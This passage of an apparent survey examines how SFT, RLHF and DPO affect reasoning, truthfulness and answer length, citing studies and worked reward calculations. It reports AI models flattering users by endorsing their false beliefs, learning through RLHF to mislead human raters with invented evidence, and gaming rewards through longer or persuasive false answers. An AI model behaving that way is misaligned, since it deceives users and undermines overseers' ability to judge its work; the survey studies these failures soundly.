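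| Test | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate science) | 33.9 | 32.8 | 33.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 27.7 | 26.4 | 32.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| Safety | 74.5 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
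| Average | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |

Jin and colleagues emphasize the average, which did not quite return to its peak. But SFT had lowered the model's scores only slightly on the three academic tests, and reinforcement learning raised two of them well above the peak. Most of the lasting loss was in following instructions. A smaller, 3-billion-parameter model recovered less, and its MMLU-Pro score remained almost 6 points below the peak.

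The survey also cites a study without an early peak, in which performance on unfamiliar tasks first fell and then recovered as SFT continued. The survey suggests that the choice of tasks may explain why the results differ.

### Training on wrong solutions

Misra and colleagues tested how much bad reasoning a model can absorb and still recover. They used OLMo-2-1B, a small open base model, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A program inserted an error into a correct solution and carried it through the remaining steps. In one problem, two thirds of a class have brown eyes, and half of those students, 6 in all, also have black hair. The correct solution finds the class size by calculating 6 × 2 = 12 and then 12 × 3/2 = 18. Changing the division by 2 to a multiplication gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72.

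The researchers trained 361 versions of the model, varying the type and position of the error and the share of corrupted solutions. After SFT on correct solutions, the model solved 43.6% of the test problems (pass@2). When every solution was corrupted, the average fell to 13.8%. Reinforcement learning on correct final answers then raised accuracy to about 60% at every level of corruption, and even the worst version ended within 2 points of the one first trained on correct solutions.

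Reinforcement learning without any SFT reached only 35.0%. SFT on eight examples of a single addition, all with wrong sums such as 655 + 115 = 26, raised the final result to 69.3%. Misra and colleagues conclude that a model learns the form of a solution from SFT and the reasoning from reinforcement learning. Eight correct sums led to only 60.9%, but it is hard to see why training on wrong arithmetic would work better, so the exact size of this difference may not be reliable.

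The measure also makes form look more important than it would to a human reader. The grading program accepted an answer only if it followed a particular marker, so a model that had not learned the format could solve a problem and still fail. Given 32 attempts, the model trained without SFT solved 80.1% of the problems, less than 10 points behind the others. The most harmful corruption was a correct chain of thought with a wrong final answer, which was worse than errors in both. At least part of the drop after SFT therefore came from learning to write a wrong number at the end. Since the tests covered only final answers, they can't establish that reinforcement learning made the steps valid again.

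The recovery does show that accuracy after SFT is a poor guide to accuracy after reinforcement learning, since the correlation between the two was close to zero across all the versions. The survey reports that early SFT checkpoints are often better starting points for reinforcement learning, and that pass@k with a large k predicts the final result better than accuracy on a single try. A separate question is whether reinforcement learning adds new ability in such cases or only makes existing ability more reliable.

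### The cost of safety training

SFT can also weaken reasoning when its examples are not meant to teach reasoning. Developers often fine-tune a finished reasoning model on harmful requests paired with refusals. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that this made models safer but worse at reasoning, and called the effect the "safety tax". *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety training to after it.

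How much safety fine-tuning reduces reasoning depends on the data. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on three safety datasets that include chains of thought. STAR-1 largely preserved the model's performance on competition mathematics but lowered it on graduate-level science, while SafeChain and R2D-R1 reduced reasoning much more. STAR-1, which also came from DeepSeek-R1, improved this model's safety score by 0.39 on a 0-to-1 scale, but improved the score of a Granite model with a different architecture and pretraining data by only 0.02.

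When Jia and colleagues trained a model on STAR-1 with reinforcement learning instead of SFT, it became safer and did slightly better on competition mathematics. Because reinforcement learning replaced SFT, this result is about avoiding the damage rather than repairing it. Developers may not need to give up SFT, though. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that SFT on refusals avoids the tax if developers freeze the model's original weights and train only a small set of added ones.

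## How well human preference judgments track truth

In RLHF, a factual error lowers an answer's reward only if it makes raters choose that answer less often. A rater may miss the error, or notice it and still prefer the answer for its other qualities.

### From a missed error to a reward

Suppose that a rater compares a true answer with a false one that sounds more confident. The rater notices the error with probability $d$ and then chooses the true answer. Otherwise the rater goes by style, and chooses the false answer with probability 0.7. The true answer then wins with probability

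$$P = d + 0.3\,(1 - d),$$

and a reward model that fits the Bradley–Terry formula exactly puts the true answer ahead by $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$.

| Errors that raters notice | Comparisons the true answer wins | Reward gap in its favor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | −0.53 |
| 20% | 44% | −0.24 |
| 30% | 51% | +0.04 |
| 50% | 65% | +0.62 |
| 90% | 93% | +2.59 |

The gap changes sign when raters notice 2/7 of the errors, or about 29%. Below that level the falsehood earns the higher reward, although no rater ever knowingly chose a falsehood. (Optimization can then enlarge even a small gap, which is a matter for the next section.)

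The share of errors raters must notice for their preferences to favor the truth depends on how strongly style attracts raters who miss the error. If those raters choose the false answer with probability $q$, the threshold is $1 - 1/(2q)$. At $q = 0.5$, style makes no difference, and noticing any errors at all is enough. At $q = 0.9$, raters must notice about 44% of errors.

Adding more raters can't correct a bias that they all share. Suppose raters who notice an error always pick the true answer, and raters who miss it pick the false answer 70% of the time. If each rater notices 20% of errors, a single rater picks the true answer 44% of the time, but a majority of five independent raters picks it only 39% of the time. A good average can also hide this bias. If half of all errors are obvious and raters notice 90% of them, while the other half are subtle and raters notice 10%, the true answer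 wins 65% of comparisons overall. But it wins only 37% of the comparisons with subtle errors, so the reward still favors the false answer in those cases.

### Which errors raters notice and penalize

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, measured how much factual errors count in overall ratings. The requests were to summarize a news article, describe a product, or explain how to do something. The answers came from four language models and the datasets' reference texts. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each answer contained any of ten types of error.

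The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request cost an answer the most. Factual errors lowered the rating too, as did misstatements of the text supplied in the prompt, but by much less. If raters treat "I don't know" as a refusal, a model trained on such ratings would lose more by abstaining than by stating a falsehood. (Four types of error had no effect in the regression, probably because they occurred in fewer than 1% of answers.)

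Factual errors take more work to find than refusals, and crowdworkers agreed less about them. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, the lowest of all the error types. Their overall impression of an answer also affected how they judged its facts. As an attention check, the researchers included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these answers, even though a summary of the wrong article is irrelevant but no less true.

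In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the models' style with hidden instructions to respond cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers carefully checked about 300 of these themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Instructed style | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | First as a share of second |
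|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Crowdworkers found the lowest rate of errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found the second-highest rate there. The crowdworkers marked the most errors in the cautious answers, which had the fewest real errors, partly because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language had no such effect.

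The last column roughly estimates $d$, the share of errors that raters notice. Only the cautious answers are above the example's 29% threshold. If raters noticed 9% of errors, the true answer in the example would win 36% of comparisons. These shares are imprecise because the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so each of their rates is based on between 6 and 15 errors. The crowdworkers' rates combine several people's votes, so individual raters may have noticed errors that the group's verdict left out, and some of the errors they marked may not have been errors. But these crowdworkers were asked to look for errors, which someone choosing the better of two answers may not do.

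Assertive answers also received higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68). This doesn't establish that raters reward assertiveness itself, since better answers may simply sound more assured. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. This is at most a hint about RLHF, because the two companies' models differ in too many other ways, but it does show that an answer can be rated highly while sounding less assertive.

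### Agreement with the user's mistakes

Raters may also favor an answer because it agrees with what the user believes. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, all now long outdated. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Suggesting a wrong answer lowered Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%.

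To find out whether human preferences encourage this, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite, or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then predicted the raters' choices:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much raters favor that feature when the others are equal. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

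Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win, but no feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A change from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, the same gap as in the example where raters notice 20% of errors. Raters therefore favored both truth and agreement, and these preferences conflict when the user is mistaken. The analysis is weakened by its use of GPT-4 to label truthfulness, since GPT-4 would have missed some errors.

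A more direct test used 266 common misconceptions, each stated by a user who asked for a comment. The researchers compared a bare correction such as "I don't think that's right", a correction with an explanation, and a paragraph that argued persuasively for the misconception. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above the bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the problem, because a bare correction is a poor answer even though it is true. The reward model usually scored the explained correction above the falsehood, but on the hardest eighth of the misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time.

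That eighth contains only about 33 statements, and some are closer to opinions than to errors, such as the claim that the Weight Watchers program is "sensible and long-standing". The false replies were also unusually strong, because the researchers had told a model to deceive its reader, sampled 4,096 replies, and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. The 45% is therefore an estimate for very persuasive falsehoods, and ordinary wrong answers should do less well with the reward model.

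Five crowdworkers judged each of the same pairs of explained corrections and persuasive falsehoods, and were not allowed to look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them had voiced the misconception, so the falsehoods they preferred had convinced a third party. As in the worked example, raters can miss an error even when it doesn't flatter them.

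### How a reward model learns to favor agreement

Later work extends these results to other reward models. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the endorsements scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%.

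They also worked out which bias in the comparisons produces such a gap. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one matter. For each such pair, one takes the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and then averages over all the pairs:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\, y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right],$$

where $y_1$ agrees with the user and $y_0$ corrects the user. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly and there is enough data, the reward favors agreement on average whenever $B(x)$ is positive.

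This condition is different from raters preferring agreement most of the time. Suppose ten answers that agree with the user's mistake are each compared with the same correction. Nine of them win 55% of their comparisons, and each adds 0.20 to the total log-odds. The tenth is so absurd that it wins only 5%, which subtracts 2.94. The average is −0.11, so the reward favors the correction even though raters leaned towards the agreeing answer in nine of the ten pairs. Counting how often raters side with the user's mistake is therefore not enough to predict what the reward model will learn.

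Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. An agreeing answer may feel more supportive, or the rater may share the user's misconception. They conjecture that if the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. This would affect chat products that collect ratings from their own users. They also mention reports, including one from OpenAI in 2025, that attribute lapses in a model's behavior to overweighting short-term preference signals.

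*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for a different kind of bias, which comes from the rater's state and is unrelated to whether the answer agrees with the prompt. According to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, a review by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), research on sycophancy does not examine how people perceive the answers. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the measured agreement users would experience as flattery, and how much as politeness or deference to someone who might know better.

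Sycophancy has sources other than preference data. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models through SFT and DPO to the released versions. They separated two behaviors that earlier studies had often counted together. One is deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model already did this, and moved further towards an answer attributed to a professor than towards one from an unreliable source. The models could have learned this from ordinary text, in which professors are more often right about their subjects.

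The other behavior is giving up a stated answer when the user objects without offering a reason or an alternative. Base models largely kept their answers. Every post-trained version, including those that had only SFT, gave them up more often than its base model did. So this behavior, too, can arise before any training on preferences, although SFT targets often come from preference-trained models and may pass it on. Human preferences can reinforce sycophancy but need not have created it, and a reward that strongly penalized it should remove it.

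### A test with human raters, and a failed replication

If raters reward whatever convinces them, RLHF could make a model more convincing without making it correct more often. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with people. In one task, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a competition problem. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for these tasks, first with SFT and then with PPO.

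The experiment used two reward models for the story questions. One was a general model trained on public votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. The other was task-specific and trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such stories. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so programs were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests out of an average of 34. This reward was chosen because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The programming half of the experiment is therefore closer to RLVR with a weak checker than to RLHF.

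The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. For 250 questions per task, they judged answers the model gave before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
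|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in all three settings, so almost none of the added approval reflected better answers. (The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.) With the task-specific reward model, the raters did worse than chance. After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. The faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the raters wrote. The raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they weren't getting careless.

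Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in this work's code while trying to build on it, as they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), a post on the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them off after fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

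With so little information, the model could hardly learn to answer correctly. After training, its accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing between two options. When Chandna and colleagues retrained it with the original code, it chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then corrected the setting with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of the full story, they also ran the new set-up with the story cut as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full story therefore accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. The change of model, the reasoning or some smaller correction must account for the rest of the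 difference from the original result.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the information given to the reward model. They argued that people who supervise a model often can't check a long source either, and that the judges in the earlier study that supplied the human verdicts had not seen the whole story. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other aids, and that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions the restriction. The objection seems right about the paper's main claim, because the paper presented its set-up as standard practice, and a developer would normally treat a reward model's inability to see the text in question as a bug.

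The reexamination did not repeat the human ratings, the setting with the task-specific reward model, or the programming experiment. The programming experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. How much this contributed to the results is unknown.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original paper's title makes. Its raters approved more wrong answers after training, and nobody has disputed those measurements. They show what can happen when the reward carries no information about the truth, which in the worked example means that $d$ is close to zero and only style counts. They don't establish that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Consistent with this reading, when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness in the same study, the models became more accurate, and the share of wrong answers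 that raters approved rose much less.

### Giving raters time, sources and help

Raters do much better under better conditions. The clearest measurement comes from a study by Hosking and colleagues, in which the researchers checked answers themselves and compared their results with those of crowdworkers. They found factual errors at nearly five times the crowdworkers' rate in ordinary answers and eleven times their rate in assertive ones. They concede that they were not strictly unbiased, since they had designed the study, but a modest bias would not explain such a large difference.

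Access to sources was not enough to close this gap. The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes checking both answers for every kind of error. Wen and colleagues' raters could consult the story, had passed a screening round, and were paid twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one. Even before the model was trained with reinforcement learning, they misjudged more than 40% of its answers. Three to five people without a time limit had produced the answer key for the same questions, so human readers were capable of the task. The raters probably lacked time more than anything else, though neither study compared the same people with and without a limit.

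Telling raters what to look for is a cheaper way to help them. Hosking and colleagues also collected overall ratings from the crowdworkers who had just gone through the list of errors. For almost every type of error, these ratings tracked the errors more closely than ratings from people who had not seen the list. Hosking and colleagues recommend using trained and well-paid raters, or carefully combining several opinions. In the worked example, combining opinions improves accuracy only if each rater is right more than half the time, so raters would need training first for subtle errors.

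Other language models can also help raters. Researchers have had models break a task into parts, write test cases, criticize an answer, or debate each other in front of a human judge. Several of these studies report that people then judged answers better or found more bugs. Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that most such studies had not tested the method on subtle, misleading errors. Unaided raters miss these errors most often, so help in finding them would change the reward most. In the example, raising the share of errors noticed from 20% to 30% would be enough to reverse the reward.

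The reward model may already contain some information about truthfulness that raters fail to supply. Sharma and colleagues had the Claude 2 reward model score replies after adding a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for accuracy and the assistant promised it. The reward model then selected truthful replies more often, but still fell well short of an ideal judge that always chose a truthful reply when there was one. On the hardest misconceptions, when the best of 4,096 replies was picked from a model told to deceive, about 25% of the ideal judge's selections were false, compared with about 75% for the reward model without the added exchange. Developers can also score factual accuracy separately from overall preference, an approach covered in a later section.

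## What optimizing for preferences does to factual accuracy, confidence and reasoning

A reward model that scores a false answer slightly above a true one does little harm by itself. The harm depends on how strongly developers then optimize a language model against it.

### How optimization enlarges a bias

The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. When one compares a true answer with a false one, the normalizing factor cancels:

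$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{true})}{\pi^*(\text{false})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{true})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{false})}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}} - r_{\text{false}}}{\beta}\right).$$

In the earlier example, raters notice 20% of errors and otherwise judge by style. They choose the true answer 44% of the time, so its reward is 0.24 lower than the false answer's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is −2.4, so training multiplies the odds of the true answer by 0.09. A model that started at even odds then gives the true answer about 8% of the time.

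At $\beta = 1$, the same model would give the true answer 44% of the time, as often as the raters chose it. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises the raters' odds to the tenth power, which would favor the true answer just as strongly if the raters preferred it by the same margin.

| Errors that raters notice | Raters choose the true answer | Model gives the true answer (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 0.5% |
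| 20% | 44% | 8% |
| 30% | 51% | 60% |
| 50% | 65% | 99.8% |

The starting odds matter too. A model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 95% would still give it 63% after training on the reward gap of −0.24. A bias that nearly wipes out a weakly held fact can therefore leave a firmly held one in first place. (Real training stops well short of the exact solution. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02, at which the formula would make the true answer less likely than 1 in 100,000.)

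*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* summarizes an analysis by Shapira and colleagues of the case where many answers are possible. According to that summary, a behavior at first becomes more common if it has a positive covariance with reward among the starting model's answers. If each answer either shows the behavior or doesn't, this means that the answers that show it have a higher average reward than those that don't.

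Stronger optimization can reverse that direction, because it favors the highest-scoring answer, even if that answer is rare. Suppose a model gives a true answer 90% of the time (reward 0), a clumsy falsehood 9% of the time (reward −1) and a persuasive falsehood 1% of the time (reward 0.5). Falsehoods score well below the truth on average, but strong optimization would favor the persuasive one.

| | True answer | Clumsy falsehood | Persuasive falsehood |
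|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| β = 1 | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| β = 0.5 | 96% | 1% | 3% |
| β = 0.2 | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| β = 0.1 | 38% | 0% | 62% |

Accuracy improves while training removes clumsy falsehoods, then collapses as persuasive ones become dominant. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, calls this pattern over-optimization: optimizing a proxy improves performance on the true objective early in training and then worsens it. A developer who stops training in time can keep the gain, but the reward rises throughout, so it can't be used to tell when to stop.

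### InstructGPT and GPT-4 before and after

Early evaluations found that RLHF made models more truthful in some respects. Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 and its post-trained versions on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions that someone who believes a common misconception might get wrong, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Since "I have no comment" counts as true, the test also measures how many answers are both true and informative.

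The table shows their results for the version with 175 billion parameters. The last column shows a variant of RLHF that also trains on ordinary pretraining text. The lower four rows show results on standard language tests, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

| | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: true | 28.4% | 51.5% | 75.5% | 71.2% |
| TruthfulQA: true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
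| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 79.1% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

SFT nearly doubled the share of true answers, but almost all of the increase came from uninformative answers. RLHF tripled the share of answers that were both true and informative. The size of this gain is less certain than its direction, because specially trained models graded the answers in the table. When people graded them, Ouyang and colleagues called the improvement "small but significant", though elsewhere in the paper they say InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

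The RLHF model became cautious when instructed to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. About 94% of its answers were then true, but only 59% were both true and informative.

InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3 on tasks where everything should come from the supplied text (21% of cases, compared with 41%). The preference stage doesn't explain this improvement, since the SFT model, as mentioned earlier, made up information even less often.

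OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar gain on TruthfulQA. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of the improvement came after RLHF. OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions. After RLHF, the model rejected the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. But when asked for the surname of a rock singer named Elvis whose father was an actor, it chose Presley instead of Perkins, the correct answer.

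RLHF is well suited to correcting common misconceptions. A base model's training data often contains both the myth and its correction, so the true answer starts with reasonable odds in the formula. An informed rater can recognize the myth without looking anything up, so the reward gap is positive. Either condition may fail for details of an obscure person's life.

The losses on standard tests became known as the alignment tax. Part of the drop in reading comprehension scores may come from wordier answers, because the score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference, and a wordier answer shares a smaller proportion. That would not explain the drop on HellaSwag, which is multiple choice.

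Mixing pretraining text into the training recovered most of the performance lost during RLHF. Strengthening the KL penalty did not, even at 100 times the usual coefficient in tests on a smaller model. This is probably because the penalty applies only to prompts in the RLHF data, so it keeps the model close to its old behavior on customers' requests but doesn't directly limit changes in reading comprehension.

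### Why the answers get longer

A reward can favor longer answers even when nobody intended it to. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained Llama 7B with PPO on three sets of preferences: WebGPT (human judgments of long answers to general questions), Stack (upvotes from the technical forum Stack Exchange) and RLCD (synthetic comparisons of dialogue). Answers grew longer on all three, most on WebGPT, where the average rose from 100 to 230 tokens.

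To find out how much of the improvement in reward came from length, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, rewards for answers of the same length barely rose, and these gains made up 2% of the total improvement. The rest came from writing longer answers. Same-length gains made up 27% of the improvement on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already near the length limit before training.

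Next they replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer was to a target length. The table shows how often simulated raters preferred each model's answers to the SFT model's.

| Reward | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The simulated raters were language models and may also favor length, but they can't have responded to length alone. The longest of eight SFT answers on WebGPT won only 48% of comparisons, even though these answers were longer than the length-trained model's. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the model produced more descriptive answers instead.

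The bias toward longer answers grew before reinforcement learning began. On WebGPT, raters preferred the longer answer in only 56% of pairs, but among answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward model learned little from most comparisons and seems to have relied on a small set of easy ones, in which the longer answer usually won.

Attempts to stop RLHF from making answers longer had mixed results. Changes to the reinforcement learning stage, such as a stronger KL penalty or a penalty on length, slowed the growth but never stopped it, and some runs failed to learn at all. Balancing the preference data by length worked well on Stack, where the model's answers became shorter than before training and beat those from standard RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the reward model trained on balanced data predicted preferences barely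 better than chance.

Singhal and colleagues did not measure factual accuracy. A longer answer contains more claims, and whether it is less accurate depends on how much the model has learned about the added material.

### FLAME: more accurate examples, less accurate models

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured how both stages of post-training affect the accuracy of long answers. Their main metric was FActScore, which was designed for biographies. A program splits an answer into individual claims, retrieves passages from Wikipedia and has a language model judge whether the passages support each claim. The score is the share of supported claims, averaged over answers.

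FActScore measures only precision, so a biography with one true sentence would score 100%. The original version penalizes answers with fewer than ten claims, but the FLAME experiments left this penalty out. FLAME reports the number of right and wrong claims beside the score, so readers can see when a model's score rises because it makes fewer claims.

A pilot study tested whether training on more accurate text makes a model more accurate. The researchers used the base Llama 2 7B model to generate two sets of biographies of 495 people, with ten biographies per person in each set. The model wrote one set unaided and the other with Wikipedia passages in the prompt, which made the second set much more accurate. The researchers then trained models on these biographies and had them write about 183 other people without Wikipedia passages.

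| Llama 2 7B | FActScore | Right / wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1 | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Base model with retrieved passages | 55.4 | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| SFT on the base model's own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with retrieval | 35.7 | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO, own biographies ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval preferred to own biographies | 23.5 | 12.7 / 34.9 |

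SFT on the more accurate biographies produced the less accurate model, though the 2.2-point difference could be noise in a test of this size. The DPO result is hard to dismiss as noise. DPO training that favored the retrieval-based biographies over the model's own cut the score to 23.5, while training on the model's own biographies, ranked by accuracy, raised it to 41.6.

Both sets of DPO pairs favored the more accurate biography, but they had different effects on the model. A biography written with retrieval contains many details the model doesn't know, and training the model towards such details encourages it to make them up. This fits Kang and colleagues' account of unfamiliar training examples. When the model writes both biographies itself, the better one is something it can already produce.

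Even raters who caught every error could make a model less accurate if the answers they preferred came from a source that knew more than the model.

#### Standard alignment

The main experiment used Llama 2 70B and ordinary instructions. The standard recipe started with SFT on 3,200 instructions with human answers from the Open Assistant project. The SFT model then wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 new instructions and scored them itself from 1 to 5 for qualities such as relevance, usefulness and clarity. DPO then trained the model on the highest-scored and lowest-scored answers to each instruction. No human compared the answers, so this stage tests the effect of optimizing for a model's preferences, a common substitute for human ones.

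FLAME changes the training method only for instructions that the SFT model judges to call for facts. These include a question about the history of coffee but not a request for a story about a pig that goes to the moon. For SFT, the base model's own answers replace the human ones on these instructions, which make up about a third of the total. For DPO, the researchers added 4,211 pairs of the model's answers, ranking the answers in each pair by the share of claims that a retrieval-based checker accepted. They dropped pairs whose answers differed greatly in helpfulness.

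The last column of the table shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers to general instructions over those of the standard recipe. Alpaca Fact and FAVA are sets of varied factual prompts.

| Llama 2 70B | Biographies: FActScore | Biographies: right / wrong | Alpaca Fact | FAVA | Preferred to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with example biographies | 53.1 | 15.3 / 13.5 | – | – | – |
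| Standard SFT | 44.7 | 21.1 / 26.8 | 38.6 | 54.4 | 27.1% |
| Standard SFT and DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 / 35.0 | 41.6 | 52.9 | 50.0% |
| Standard SFT, DPO for accuracy only | 47.1 | 19.8 / 23.9 | 48.2 | 57.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME SFT, standard DPO | 46.3 | 24.0 / 28.7 | 43.9 | 55.0 | 50.4% |
| FLAME SFT and DPO | 47.9 | 25.9 / 28.5 | 48.7 | 58.9 | 51.2% |

Standard DPO greatly raised the judge's helpfulness ratings and made answers longer, by 22% on biographies and 64% or more on the other prompts. The average biography gained 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 wrong ones, because the model was adding details about people it had little information about. Only 30% of the net added claims were correct, compared with 44% of all claims before DPO.

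On other prompts, the extra length hurt accuracy less. The score on Alpaca Fact rose by three points. The FAVA score, which is averaged over answers, fell by 1.5 points, but the share of correct claims pooled across all answers rose from 45% to 51%. The finding that standard alignment produces longer and less accurate answers therefore holds for biographies, but only partly for factual questions in general.

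DPO can also raise accuracy on biographies, as it did in Becker and colleagues' test of OLMo 3, where the model began to refuse many more requests as well. Whether DPO raises or lowers accuracy depends on the preference data.

FLAME raised the biography score by 5.6 points over the standard recipe with no loss of helpfulness. The average biography had slightly more correct claims and 6.5 fewer wrong ones, whereas DPO for accuracy alone reduced the number of correct claims. The change to SFT accounts for most of the gain. In the researchers' examples, the model mostly kept its detailed answers but wrote less about rare subjects, such as the actress Marianne McAndrew.

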